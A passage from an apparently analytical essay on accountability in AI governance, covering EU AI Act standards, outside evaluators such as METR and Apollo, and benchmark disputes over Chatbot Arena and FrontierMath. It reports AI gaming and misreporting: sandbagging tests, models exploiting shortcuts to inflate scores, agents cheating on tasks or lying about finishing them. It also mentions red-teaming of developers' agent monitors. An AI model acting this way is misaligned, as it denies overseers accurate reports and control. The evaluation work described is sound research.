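The Commission can refuse to cite a poor standard, and its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 made that threat believable. But refusing a standard does not give companies a better one, so Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if, for example, the standards arrive late or do not adequately address fundamental rights. A company that followed these specifications would also have a presumption of conformity.

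This power looks like a penalty default, a fallback that every party has reason to avoid. If the Commission used it, companies would lose much of their influence over the text, and the standards bodies would lose sales and prestige. The Commission would have to do highly technical work with a small staff and take the blame for any mistakes. It might not be able to reuse JTC 21's drafts freely, because experts assign the rights in their contributions to CEN and CENELEC.

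The threat was weak in practice because the Commission showed little desire to carry it out. In February 2026, when the standards were already late, it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications. It would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate, and in the meantime it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Experts who disagreed about a draft therefore had little reason to fear that the Commission would soon take over the work.

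EU legislators then removed another source of pressure by passing the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed some of the Act's rules to allow time for the standards. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and border control were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI safety components in regulated products a year later. Under those dates, companies would have had to comply without the protection of cited standards. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for the safety components.

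Companies that found the rules burdensome gained 12 to 16 months because a committee on which many of them sit was late. There is no evidence that they delayed the work on purpose, and the difficulty of the subject explains much of the delay. The postponement also helped small companies that had no part in the delay. But it benefited some of the people who could have prevented the delay, when a penalty default should leave such people worse off if they fail.

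Most of the harm from postponement falls on the people the Act is meant to protect. Under the new timetable, the rules will cover systems already in service on these dates only if their design later changes significantly. A company could introduce a recruitment system in November 2027 and avoid the requirements for years if it made no significant design changes. Each postponement increases the number of such systems.

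Most of the standards were still unfinished in late 2026. JTC 21 had 40 projects in November 2025, including those already published, and intended 31 of them to become harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. EN 18286 received its citation about ten weeks before that quarter ended. The high-risk rules will now start in a year, so the remaining standards, on matters such as risk management, data and human oversight, would need to appear well before then for companies to use them.

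The threat would be more credible with a deadline. The Commission could announce that it will publish its own specification on a subject if JTC 21 has not delivered a standard by, say, six months before the rules apply, and start drafting early enough that JTC 21 believes it. But JTC 21 might meet the deadline by cutting short the discussion that is supposed to give its standards legitimacy.

### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

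The EU used a different method for general-purpose models. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice, while companies and other groups commented on successive versions. The experts finished in July 2025, less than a year after they began. National standards bodies had no vote. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed while Meta refused.

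The code is free to read and the experts who led the work are publicly named, so it is easier to know whom to criticise than with JTC 21. A company that signs the code does not get a presumption of conformity, but it can use the code to show the AI Office how it meets its obligations. One commitment requires companies to say who oversees, manages, monitors and independently checks the most serious risks from their models, and to give these people enough money, staff and information. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment in detail and provides a checklist. It appeared more than a year after the experts had finished writing the code.

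The faster method has also drawn complaints. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that the Ombudsman has been examining possible gaps between the Act and the code, including on how companies report energy consumption. The experts have finished their work and have no continuing duty to explain any omissions, so the Commission, which approved the code, would have to answer for them.

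## Private organisations that test frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of the day. Nobody votes on the work of the private organisations that test them, whereas national standards bodies can vote down a European standard. These organisations need a developer's permission to examine a model before its release, so the developer decides much of what they can see and publish. Two of the best known are METR, a Californian non-profit, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people who use or evaluate them.

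### How an evaluation runs

The developer usually starts the process by inviting an evaluator. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work. In an independent evaluation, an organisation such as METR or Apollo applies its own methods to an early version of a model. In a methodology review, outsiders check tests that OpenAI has run itself. OpenAI also asks specialists, such as biologists, to try the model on tasks from their field and judge how much it would help a novice.

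For GPT-5, OpenAI gave evaluators early versions of the model and some of its own test results. Those working on cybersecurity and biology also got versions with fewer safeguards, because a model's refusals may keep evaluators from seeing what it can do. Some evaluators could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that surveys developers, that outside assessors of its earlier o3 model had tested both early versions and the final candidates for release. Testing the final candidates matters because a developer may change a model after the first tests.

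Apollo's evaluation of GPT-5.5 shows that the written reasoning can reveal a reason for caution that the answers alone do not. Apollo tested whether the model would "sandbag", or deliberately do badly, when it understood that high scores might lead to its losing abilities or not being released. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), GPT-5.5 still scored 100 per cent on two versions of the test and 99.6 per cent on a third task. But in 52 per cent of these samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the samples in the comparison condition.

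METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can be expected to complete with a given reliability. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Its reviewers then found that the model had completed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when they stopped counting those successes. A peer would need to read the transcripts as well as the scores to check this correction.

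The work can take weeks or months. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates* page. In October, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI. For its study of how fast AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR interviewed employees and received internal data from the company over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

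### Who can block publication, and who pays

Developers seldom reveal the terms on which evaluators work, but OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts. One excerpt lets assessors publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI has approved it in writing. It also classes an unreleased model's outputs, and anything an assessor creates using the model, as OpenAI's confidential information. A second excerpt makes an exception for results from a model's public version. An evaluator could therefore repeat a test after release and publish the result, but not if the test needs a version with fewer safeguards.

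OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The excerpts do not limit its approval to those grounds, so an assessor has to trust OpenAI not to refuse approval because a finding is embarrassing. OpenAI has let METR, Apollo and others publish reports on its models, which suggests that it doesn't routinely refuse. Outsiders cannot tell how often assessors have softened a draft to get it approved.

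Anthropic's terms for METR's 2026 study were different. The company could redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. This right is valuable because it at least lets METR warn readers when a conclusion rests on evidence they can't see.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and promises that payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline the money. METR accepts none from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses large amounts of free model access from the companies. Its donors include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. In the six months to August 2026 it raised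 commitments of about $71 million, seven times the annual allocation of CAISI, the US government's testing centre, although METR may spend the money over several years. Few evaluators can expect support on this scale, and Tech Policy Press has published a proposal for developers to pay into a common fund, on the grounds that philanthropy is too unpredictable.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

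Anthropic publishes risk reports explaining why it believes its models pose little danger. Its February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) reviewed this argument using some non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support it.

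Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how people at Anthropic used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and its own earlier research had shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also concentrated on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research well before it could do all of it.

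Suppose 20 randomly chosen employees answer a question and none says that the model could replace a researcher. At the 95 per cent confidence level, up to 14 per cent of all employees might still think that it could. If only 19 of the 20 answered, the limit rises to about 15 per cent. The miscount was careless but would hardly change the result, whereas the small sample leaves a lot of room for error. A larger sample would have reduced that error but would not have fixed the framing.

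METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but by May it had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. The review appeared after Opus 4.6 was in use, so it could improve the argument for releasing the model but not influence the release.

Anthropic responded to the criticism by preparing changes to its public report. METR published both its original review and a version updated for those changes, and explained the differences, so readers can see what the company got wrong the first time. But readers cannot see everything behind the review, because Anthropic gave METR extra non-public material and METR also used confidential information from an earlier review, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

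METR had much deeper access when it examined the same subject in Anthropic's August report. It read a private version of the report and could compare it with the public one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

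Using Anthropic's figures, METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was literally consistent with its central estimate, and the private report also said the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But a reader of the public version could easily have thought the company was further from a factor of two than Anthropic itself believed. Only someone with access to both versions could have spotted this.

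### The missing evidence

In its larger study of Anthropic, published the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI. The estimate was very uncertain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi gives METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, which means that progress that used to take a year would take about four to nine months.

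Readers had little chance of narrowing this range themselves. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative. The researchers listed the important kinds of evidence that they could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. Much of the hidden evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert opinion on it would have been useful.

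Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said METR had been free to reach its own conclusions, and he acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check. But he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

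That second reason is a serious one, since publicly explaining what speeds up AI research could speed it up elsewhere. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and outsiders could not tell whether a given redaction protected safety or the business. A second evaluator, bound by the same duty of confidentiality, could have read the full study while exposing the secrets to only a few more people. It could then have reported whether the evidence supported METR's conclusions and whether the redactions were wider than necessary.

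### The people evaluators answer to

Private evaluators deal with four groups that might hold them to account:

| Who judges | What they can usually see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The tests of their own models and the draft report | Correct errors, demand redactions, refuse approval or future access |
| Funders | Published work and anything they request | Reduce or withdraw support |
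| Other evaluators | Published methods and results, seldom the confidential evidence | Criticise, repeat tests on public models, refuse to cooperate |
| Researchers and other readers | Published reports | Criticise, or stop relying on the evaluator |

The developers have the best information and the strongest sanction, but they are also the companies under examination. Adan and colleagues cite Whittaker's argument that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could make them lose access, even if nobody censors them. Adan and colleagues' framework treats a philanthropic grant as something an evaluator controls while it lasts, but credits from a company as only partly under its control. Donations to METR therefore protect its salaries better than its access to models. METR's experience with Anthropic is still encouraging, because the company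 gave it more access after the critical review in May. A developer less interested in appearing open might have reacted differently.

Confidentiality restricts peers more than it restricts developers. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which unreleased model they are testing and for whom, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules give developers good reason to trust METR, but they also prevent Apollo's staff and most of METR's own from questioning the work. The October exercise at OpenAI allowed more peer scrutiny because people from METR and Redwood Research worked on it together and could challenge each other's judgement.

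Peers and other readers argue about published reports. After METR's November study, thezvi pointed out that METR's staff had not expected such a large acceleration. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Another, Ajeya Cotra, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's official finding was only that the July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Readers could compare METR's estimate with earlier forecasts and see that not all its staff described the result in the same way. METR also found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic had redacted the analysis behind that finding, which limited the discussion.

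The wider public has no right to an explanation from an evaluator. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September 2026, but he did so to advise on incidents involving AI agents, not to answer for METR's conduct. METR has disclosed some of its failures. In August it reported that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models and later probed its systems, and said it believed they had not reached sensitive information. Outsiders had to rely on METR for this account.

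### Rules that developers and evaluators have written

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, published a report on third-party assessment in 2025. It distinguishes three purposes:

- **Confirmation** checks the developer's own work, by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or following its argument from the evidence to the conclusion.
- **Robustness** testing uses different methods to see whether the developer's conclusion still holds.
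- **Supplementation** adds expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

METR's reviews of the risk reports are examples of confirmation, and Apollo's sandbagging test is one of robustness testing. The distinction helps readers because a developer may argue carefully from a faulty test or draw a conclusion that a sound test does not support. The Forum also gives sensible advice on priorities, such as repeating tests where a model falls just below a danger threshold.

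The report sets no requirements, however, not even that members invite an outside assessor, so there is no compliance to check. The Forum describes it as an account of what members do or have considered, and leaves developers to decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them.

OpenAI's playbook of May 2026 is more specific about method. OpenAI asks evaluators to state whether they are measuring the most a model can do, comparing several models or testing safeguards. They should also describe the tasks, the exact system tested, the tools it could use, and the time and computing power it had, because these choices can change the result a great deal. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in one cybersecurity test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that models process), performance rose by up to 59 per cent and was still climbing.

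Under the playbook, evaluators should also check for problems that make scores misleading. A model may have seen the answers during training, refused some tasks, found a shortcut or deliberately underperformed, and some tasks may be impossible to complete. OpenAI cites METR's correction of the GPT-5.4 result as one example of good practice.

These recommendations would help peers to review one another's work, but OpenAI wrote them for organisations that test its own models. It asks capability evaluators to run at least one baseline with Codex, its own coding agent. This is technically reasonable, since a weaker set-up might understate what users can do with the model, but it also gives OpenAI more influence over the test. The playbook leaves open how to evaluate claims that a model is misaligned, which is a large part of what METR and Apollo do. It also doesn't address OpenAI's right to approve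 publications.

OpenAI has not set up an independent check on whether anyone follows the playbook. An evaluator who ignored it might lose OpenAI's goodwill and perhaps access to its models. If OpenAI ignored it by withholding information that evaluators needed, they could complain or refuse to take part, but refusing would leave them with nothing to test.

Evaluators have tried to set their own minimum conditions through AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, an evaluator should have enough time and computing power. It should at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and preferably be able to examine the model's internal workings. It should also control the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results. It is debatable whether METR's study of Anthropic would meet the last condition, because METR formed its own conclusions but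 could not present much of its best evidence.

AEF-1 relies largely on evaluators to be candid about the conditions they worked under, and no outside body appears to enforce it. An evaluator that breached it would mainly lose some credibility with its peers. The standard could still strengthen evaluators' position in negotiations with developers. An evaluator that insists on control over its conclusions may lose the job to a more accommodating rival, but a developer has fewer alternatives if all the respected evaluators insist on the same terms. For this to work, evaluators would have to refuse to treat an evaluation done under worse terms as independent, even when a friend or close collaborator had carried it out.

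### The AI Assurance Levels

Readers need to know whether an assessment followed the rules and how much it can establish. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The higher the level, the less an auditor has to take on trust from the developer.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best existing practice; proposed as the minimum for all frontier AI |
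| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems and processes, with fewer untested assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

A company could pass an audit at the first level by giving the auditor a well-behaved model while its staff used a more dangerous one internally. At the second level, the auditor would also look at internal use, security and how executives made safety decisions. Even this auditor might miss a determined deception, such as a hidden set of records. To rule that out, auditors would need technical ways to verify what a company does with its computers, which researchers have not yet developed well enough.

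METR's study of Anthropic seems to lie between the first two levels. METR interviewed staff, saw results from unreleased models and looked at the company's research as a whole, which goes well beyond testing one system. But it examined only one question and worked mostly with data Anthropic supplied. If such studies become more common, AAL-1 will no longer describe the best existing practice.

Brundage and colleagues found that assessments of frontier models generally rely on public information and publicly available products. Readers often can't learn the exact conditions of a test, whether its result applies elsewhere, or whether someone softened or withheld bad news. Results also go out of date, because a developer can change a model or its safeguards within days of an audit. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically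 when those conditions change.

There are also very few people to do this work. The Frontier Model Forum noted that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments. METR's website names fewer than 30 technical staff. Between September and early November 2026, METR published an evaluation of a new Anthropic model, two reviews of the August risk report, the larger study of Anthropic and the test of OpenAI's monitoring. That workload leaves little time to review its peers. The shortage also makes it hard to find a reviewer who neither has worked with the evaluator under review nor hopes to.

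Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties and requiring a waiting period when people move between auditors and AI companies. These rules would make reviewers more independent, though in a small field a long waiting period would exclude some of the most knowledgeable people. An evaluator that assigned its own audit's assurance level would also have a reason to choose the higher of two possible levels, which is one argument for accreditation by an outside body.

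### Public rankings of models

A public comparison of models can put pressure on developers even if they have not agreed to a confidential study. In a hypothetical example, a security company measures how often AI agents from five developers cheat on their tasks across 25 scenarios, and publishes the results. The three best agents cheat in 1, 4 and 8 per cent of runs, and the other two in more than half.

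The small differences between the first three agents may not mean much, because adding or removing a single scenario could change their order. If the company ran all 25 scenarios equally often, a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would have a rate of 4 per cent. One or two unusual scenarios could not produce the much higher rates of the last two agents, so their developers would have more to explain.

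Readers of such a ranking would also need to know about its publisher's commercial ties. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, has links with two leading developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Anthropic has used Gray Swan's tests to assess its own models. Such links would not show that a ranking was biased, but if the publisher's partners ranked highest, another evaluator should check how the publisher chose the scenarios and rerun a sample of them.

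If the lowest-ranked developers' next models cheated less, that would suggest that publication had put pressure on the developers, though they might simply have trained the models to do well in the published scenarios. The publisher could guard against this by keeping some scenarios secret, replacing them regularly, and letting an independent evaluator inspect them.

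## Disputes over public AI benchmarks

Anyone can look up a model's score on a public AI benchmark, but readers seldom know about the dealings between the benchmark's provider and the developers it ranks. In 2025, outside critics challenged two well-known providers over such dealings. One runs Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by public vote. The other, Epoch AI, is a non-profit research institute that produced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

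### How votes become a ranking

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The project became a company called LMArena, now called Arena.

Arena turns these "battles" into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a method that also ranks chess players. Each competitor *i* has a positive strength π*ᵢ*, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is

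π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*).

Arena reports models' strengths on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent of the time. Two models can be compared without a direct match if a chain of common opponents connects them. But the method assumes that each score is an unbiased estimate of one model's strength.

### What a competitor found

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's practices broke this assumption. Many of them worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the ranking. In November 2024 they asked the organisers why a Cohere model seemed to appear in too few battles. In the discussions that followed, they learned that some developers were privately testing several versions of a model at once.

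Their study covered about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena had released most of the data. They also collected about 5,800 battles from the website, including models' answers about their identity, which helped them trace unnamed models to developers. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for models that handle images. They found no private variants from academic laboratories. A developer could see all its private scores and release only the best variant.

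Battles also supply developers with prompts from real users. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of this data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7 per cent. Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but listed only 47 as retired.

To measure how much training on Arena data helped, the researchers trained three versions of a small model, taking none, 30 per cent or 70 per cent of the training examples from Arena. They then compared each version with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts. The win rate rose from 23.5 per cent with no Arena data to 49.9 per cent with 70 per cent. Scores on a general knowledge test did not improve, so the model had apparently learned to answer Arena's kind of question. However, another AI model judged the answers, so the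 experiment doesn't show how much of the difference human voters would have noticed.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between.

Chance can easily produce such a gap. If a model is evenly matched with its opponents and nobody votes for a tie, the standard error of its score after *n* votes is roughly 347/√*n* points. That is about 11 points after 1,000 votes. A single score is as likely to be too low as too high. But if a developer tests several identical copies and publishes only the highest score, the published score will on average be too high by the following amounts:

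| Identical copies tested | Average inflation after 1,000 votes each | Average inflation after 3,000 votes each |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

These scores would be inflated even if every vote was honest, because readers never see the lower scores. Real variants differ from one another, so the winner will usually be somewhat better at pleasing Arena's voters as well as luckier. Singh and colleagues also tested two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models ranked between them.

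The paper's simulations are less convincing. A summary in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text gives a gain of about 50 from testing 20. The two figures can't both be right under the same assumptions, because testing more variants can only raise the expected top score.

### Arena's reply

Arena objected that the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated that a developer would gain about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in. The simple calculation above gives 14 points, so Arena's estimate is plausible and 100 points is far too high for luck alone. But if Arena pools old votes with new ones, 3,000 fresh votes would only halve the advantage, and by then the developer may have used the score to launch its model.

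Arena also pointed out that the error margins of the two identical models overlapped. This is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism. The same model had moved four places by chance, and a developer with a choice of scores could keep the higher one.

Arena said that open models made up 40.9 per cent of the data, not 8.8 per cent. Singh and colleagues gave 8.9 per cent as the share of fully open-source models alone. With open-weight models included, their total is 38.6 per cent, close to Arena's figure.

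The accusation of favouritism is harder to settle. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many variants as Arena's system could handle. It had tested nine for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But it also promised to state explicitly that every developer could test multiple variants, which suggests the earlier policy had not made this clear.

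Arena had been willing to criticise a large developer earlier that April, when it said Meta should have made clear that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). It also released more than 2,000 of the model's battles and tightened its rules. But Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena's first responses to *The Leaderboard Illusion* did not address the unpublished scores.

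### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues made five demands. Arena (2026) had met one of them in full by the April 2026 version of its policy:

| Demand | Policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Only the developer receives private scores, and it may withdraw a variant during testing |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No fixed limit |
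| Retire the same share of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty about scores | Public models usually have equal chances, but new and leading ones may appear more often |
| List all retired models | Adopted |

If a score includes votes from before the model's release, Arena also marks it as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This goes further than its original promise, which covered only developers that had tested more than ten variants in parallel. Arena also added a public log of changes to its methods (LMArena, 2025).

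On the three steps of accountability, Arena gave an explanation, a competitor and other experts questioned it, and Arena made some corrections. But it rejected the most important demand without penalty. The critics had no one to appeal to, and under the 2026 policy people with a complaint can still only send an email or comment on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

The dispute did not harm Arena commercially. The company announced its first large investment in May 2025 and began selling evaluations that September. In January 2026, a funding round valued it at $1.7 billion, and its customers included OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*). By June, paid evaluations were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). Another funding round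 valued the company at $3.1 billion in October.

Arena now presents itself as the neutral third party the world needs to measure AI safety, according to Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones*. It has added a ranking of how often models take unauthorised actions or lie about finishing a task. OpenAI's models lead the preliminary results, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. OpenAI is also an Arena customer, which is a good reason to let an outsider check the ranking, though it is not evidence of bias.

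In *$100M in eight months*, Arena thanked its users for their votes and made a comparison with democracy, in which "participation is critical". Users can vote on the models' answers, but not on the company's rules, its customers or which scores it publishes.

### FrontierMath's undisclosed sponsor

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems that can take an expert hours or days, and Epoch AI kept nearly all of them secret so that developers could not train their models on the answers. Few people knew that OpenAI already had them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems and owned them.

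The facts came out in stages:

- **Before the announcement,** Epoch AI asked OpenAI for permission to name it publicly, as their contract required. Many of the mathematicians did not know about the arrangement.
- **In November 2024,** Epoch AI presented the benchmark without mentioning OpenAI.
- **On 20 December 2024,** OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, when most rivals managed around 2 per cent. Epoch AI had by then received permission to acknowledge OpenAI's support, but it did not explain who owned the problems or could see the solutions.
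- **In January 2025,** after contributors and other critics complained online, Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's ownership and access.

The contract explains why Epoch AI did not name OpenAI in public, but Epoch AI acknowledged that it could still have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying. Some of them might then have refused to take part. One commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* thought that a number of contributors worried about AI safety would not have helped if they had known about OpenAI's exclusive access.

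The arrangement also cast doubt on o3's score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, said the institute could not vouch for the result until it had run its own test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. An Epoch AI employee said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, but outsiders could not check whether it kept that promise. Even if it did, OpenAI could have used the problems to compare versions of a model and keep the best, much as developers could on Arena.

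Epoch AI's own result for o3, published in April 2025, was close to 10 per cent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* points out that OpenAI had tested a pre-release version and that the set of problems had changed since then. The gap between this result and OpenAI's is therefore not evidence that OpenAI cheated, but it shows that the original headline was a poor guide to the model people could use.

### What Epoch AI changed

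Epoch AI admitted that it had not communicated clearly enough. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they began work, and to disclose both publicly. It also set aside 50 of the 300 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions.

This holdout set can expose only a large advantage. Suppose a model solves 25 per cent of the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has. The standard error of the difference between that score and a similar score on the other 50 is

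√(0.25 × 0.75/250 + 0.25 × 0.75/50) ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 percentage points.

The model would have to score below about 12 per cent on the holdout set for the gap to reach two standard errors. OpenAI could also pay mathematicians to solve the 50 questions, although this would be a deliberate attempt to defeat the check.

FrontierMath's web page still states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) repeats the statement beside the scores. But OpenAI kept its ownership and access, and Epoch AI still needs OpenAI's written permission to share the commissioned problems with anyone else.

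Most of Epoch AI's money comes from grants and donations, including $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Funders* also lists paid or joint work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the EU's AI Office, though it may leave out projects worth less than $30,000. Epoch AI considers whether it will have full editorial independence when it chooses partners. It invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, which gives it a small financial interest in the industry it measures. Readers can at least take these ties into account now, which they could not do in November 2024.

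### Errors in the secret problems

The critics of 2025 missed a more basic fault in FrontierMath, errors in the problems themselves. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version appeared a month later, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the institute corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the benchmark. Researchers had been citing FrontierMath scores for a year and a half.

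Secrecy protected the problems from developers, but it also prevented most mathematicians from checking one another's answers. Only 12 of the remaining 338 problems are public. OpenAI was unusually well placed to find mistakes, and Epoch AI lists a 2026 "FrontierMath Data Audit" with OpenAI among its projects. A panel of mathematicians with no link to either organisation could have done the same work under a duty of confidentiality, if OpenAI had agreed.

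Publishing a benchmark's tasks doesn't guarantee that anyone will check them in time. SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming skill, has a public version with 731 tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its endorsement of the benchmark after finding that roughly 30 per cent of these tasks were flawed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. One task asked for a single space, but its hidden test expected two. By then, the best models' scores had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. Such results can inform OpenAI's decisions about whether a model is safe to release.

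OpenAI had a commercial reason to dislike the test, since its coding agent did much worse on it than on other tests. Cohere had a similar interest in criticising Arena. As with the audit firms, competitors may be harsh reviewers, but they may also be the only people with enough knowledge and incentive to check the benchmarks.

### A procedure for challenging a score

These critics depended heavily on luck. Cohere's researchers began asking questions because their own model seemed to appear too rarely, and the mathematicians had inside knowledge because they had written the problems. An ordinary reader of either benchmark would have been unlikely to notice anything wrong. Even the experts had no right to see Arena's private scores or Epoch AI's contract, and they objected after developers had used the results.

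Singh and colleagues themselves call Chatbot Arena the "de facto standard" for comparing models. Abdu and Jacobs object to giving evaluations an authority that only standards have earned. They use NIST's definition, under which a standard is an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts and typically approved by a recognised professional body. Chatbot Arena sets its own rules. Experts wrote FrontierMath, but no recognised professional body approved it, and OpenAI's role was hidden from many of those experts.

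Abdu and Jacobs also warn that the same evaluation may serve as an advertisement and as evidence for or against regulation. An advertiser can reasonably choose its best result, but a regulator who relies on that result needs to know about the others.

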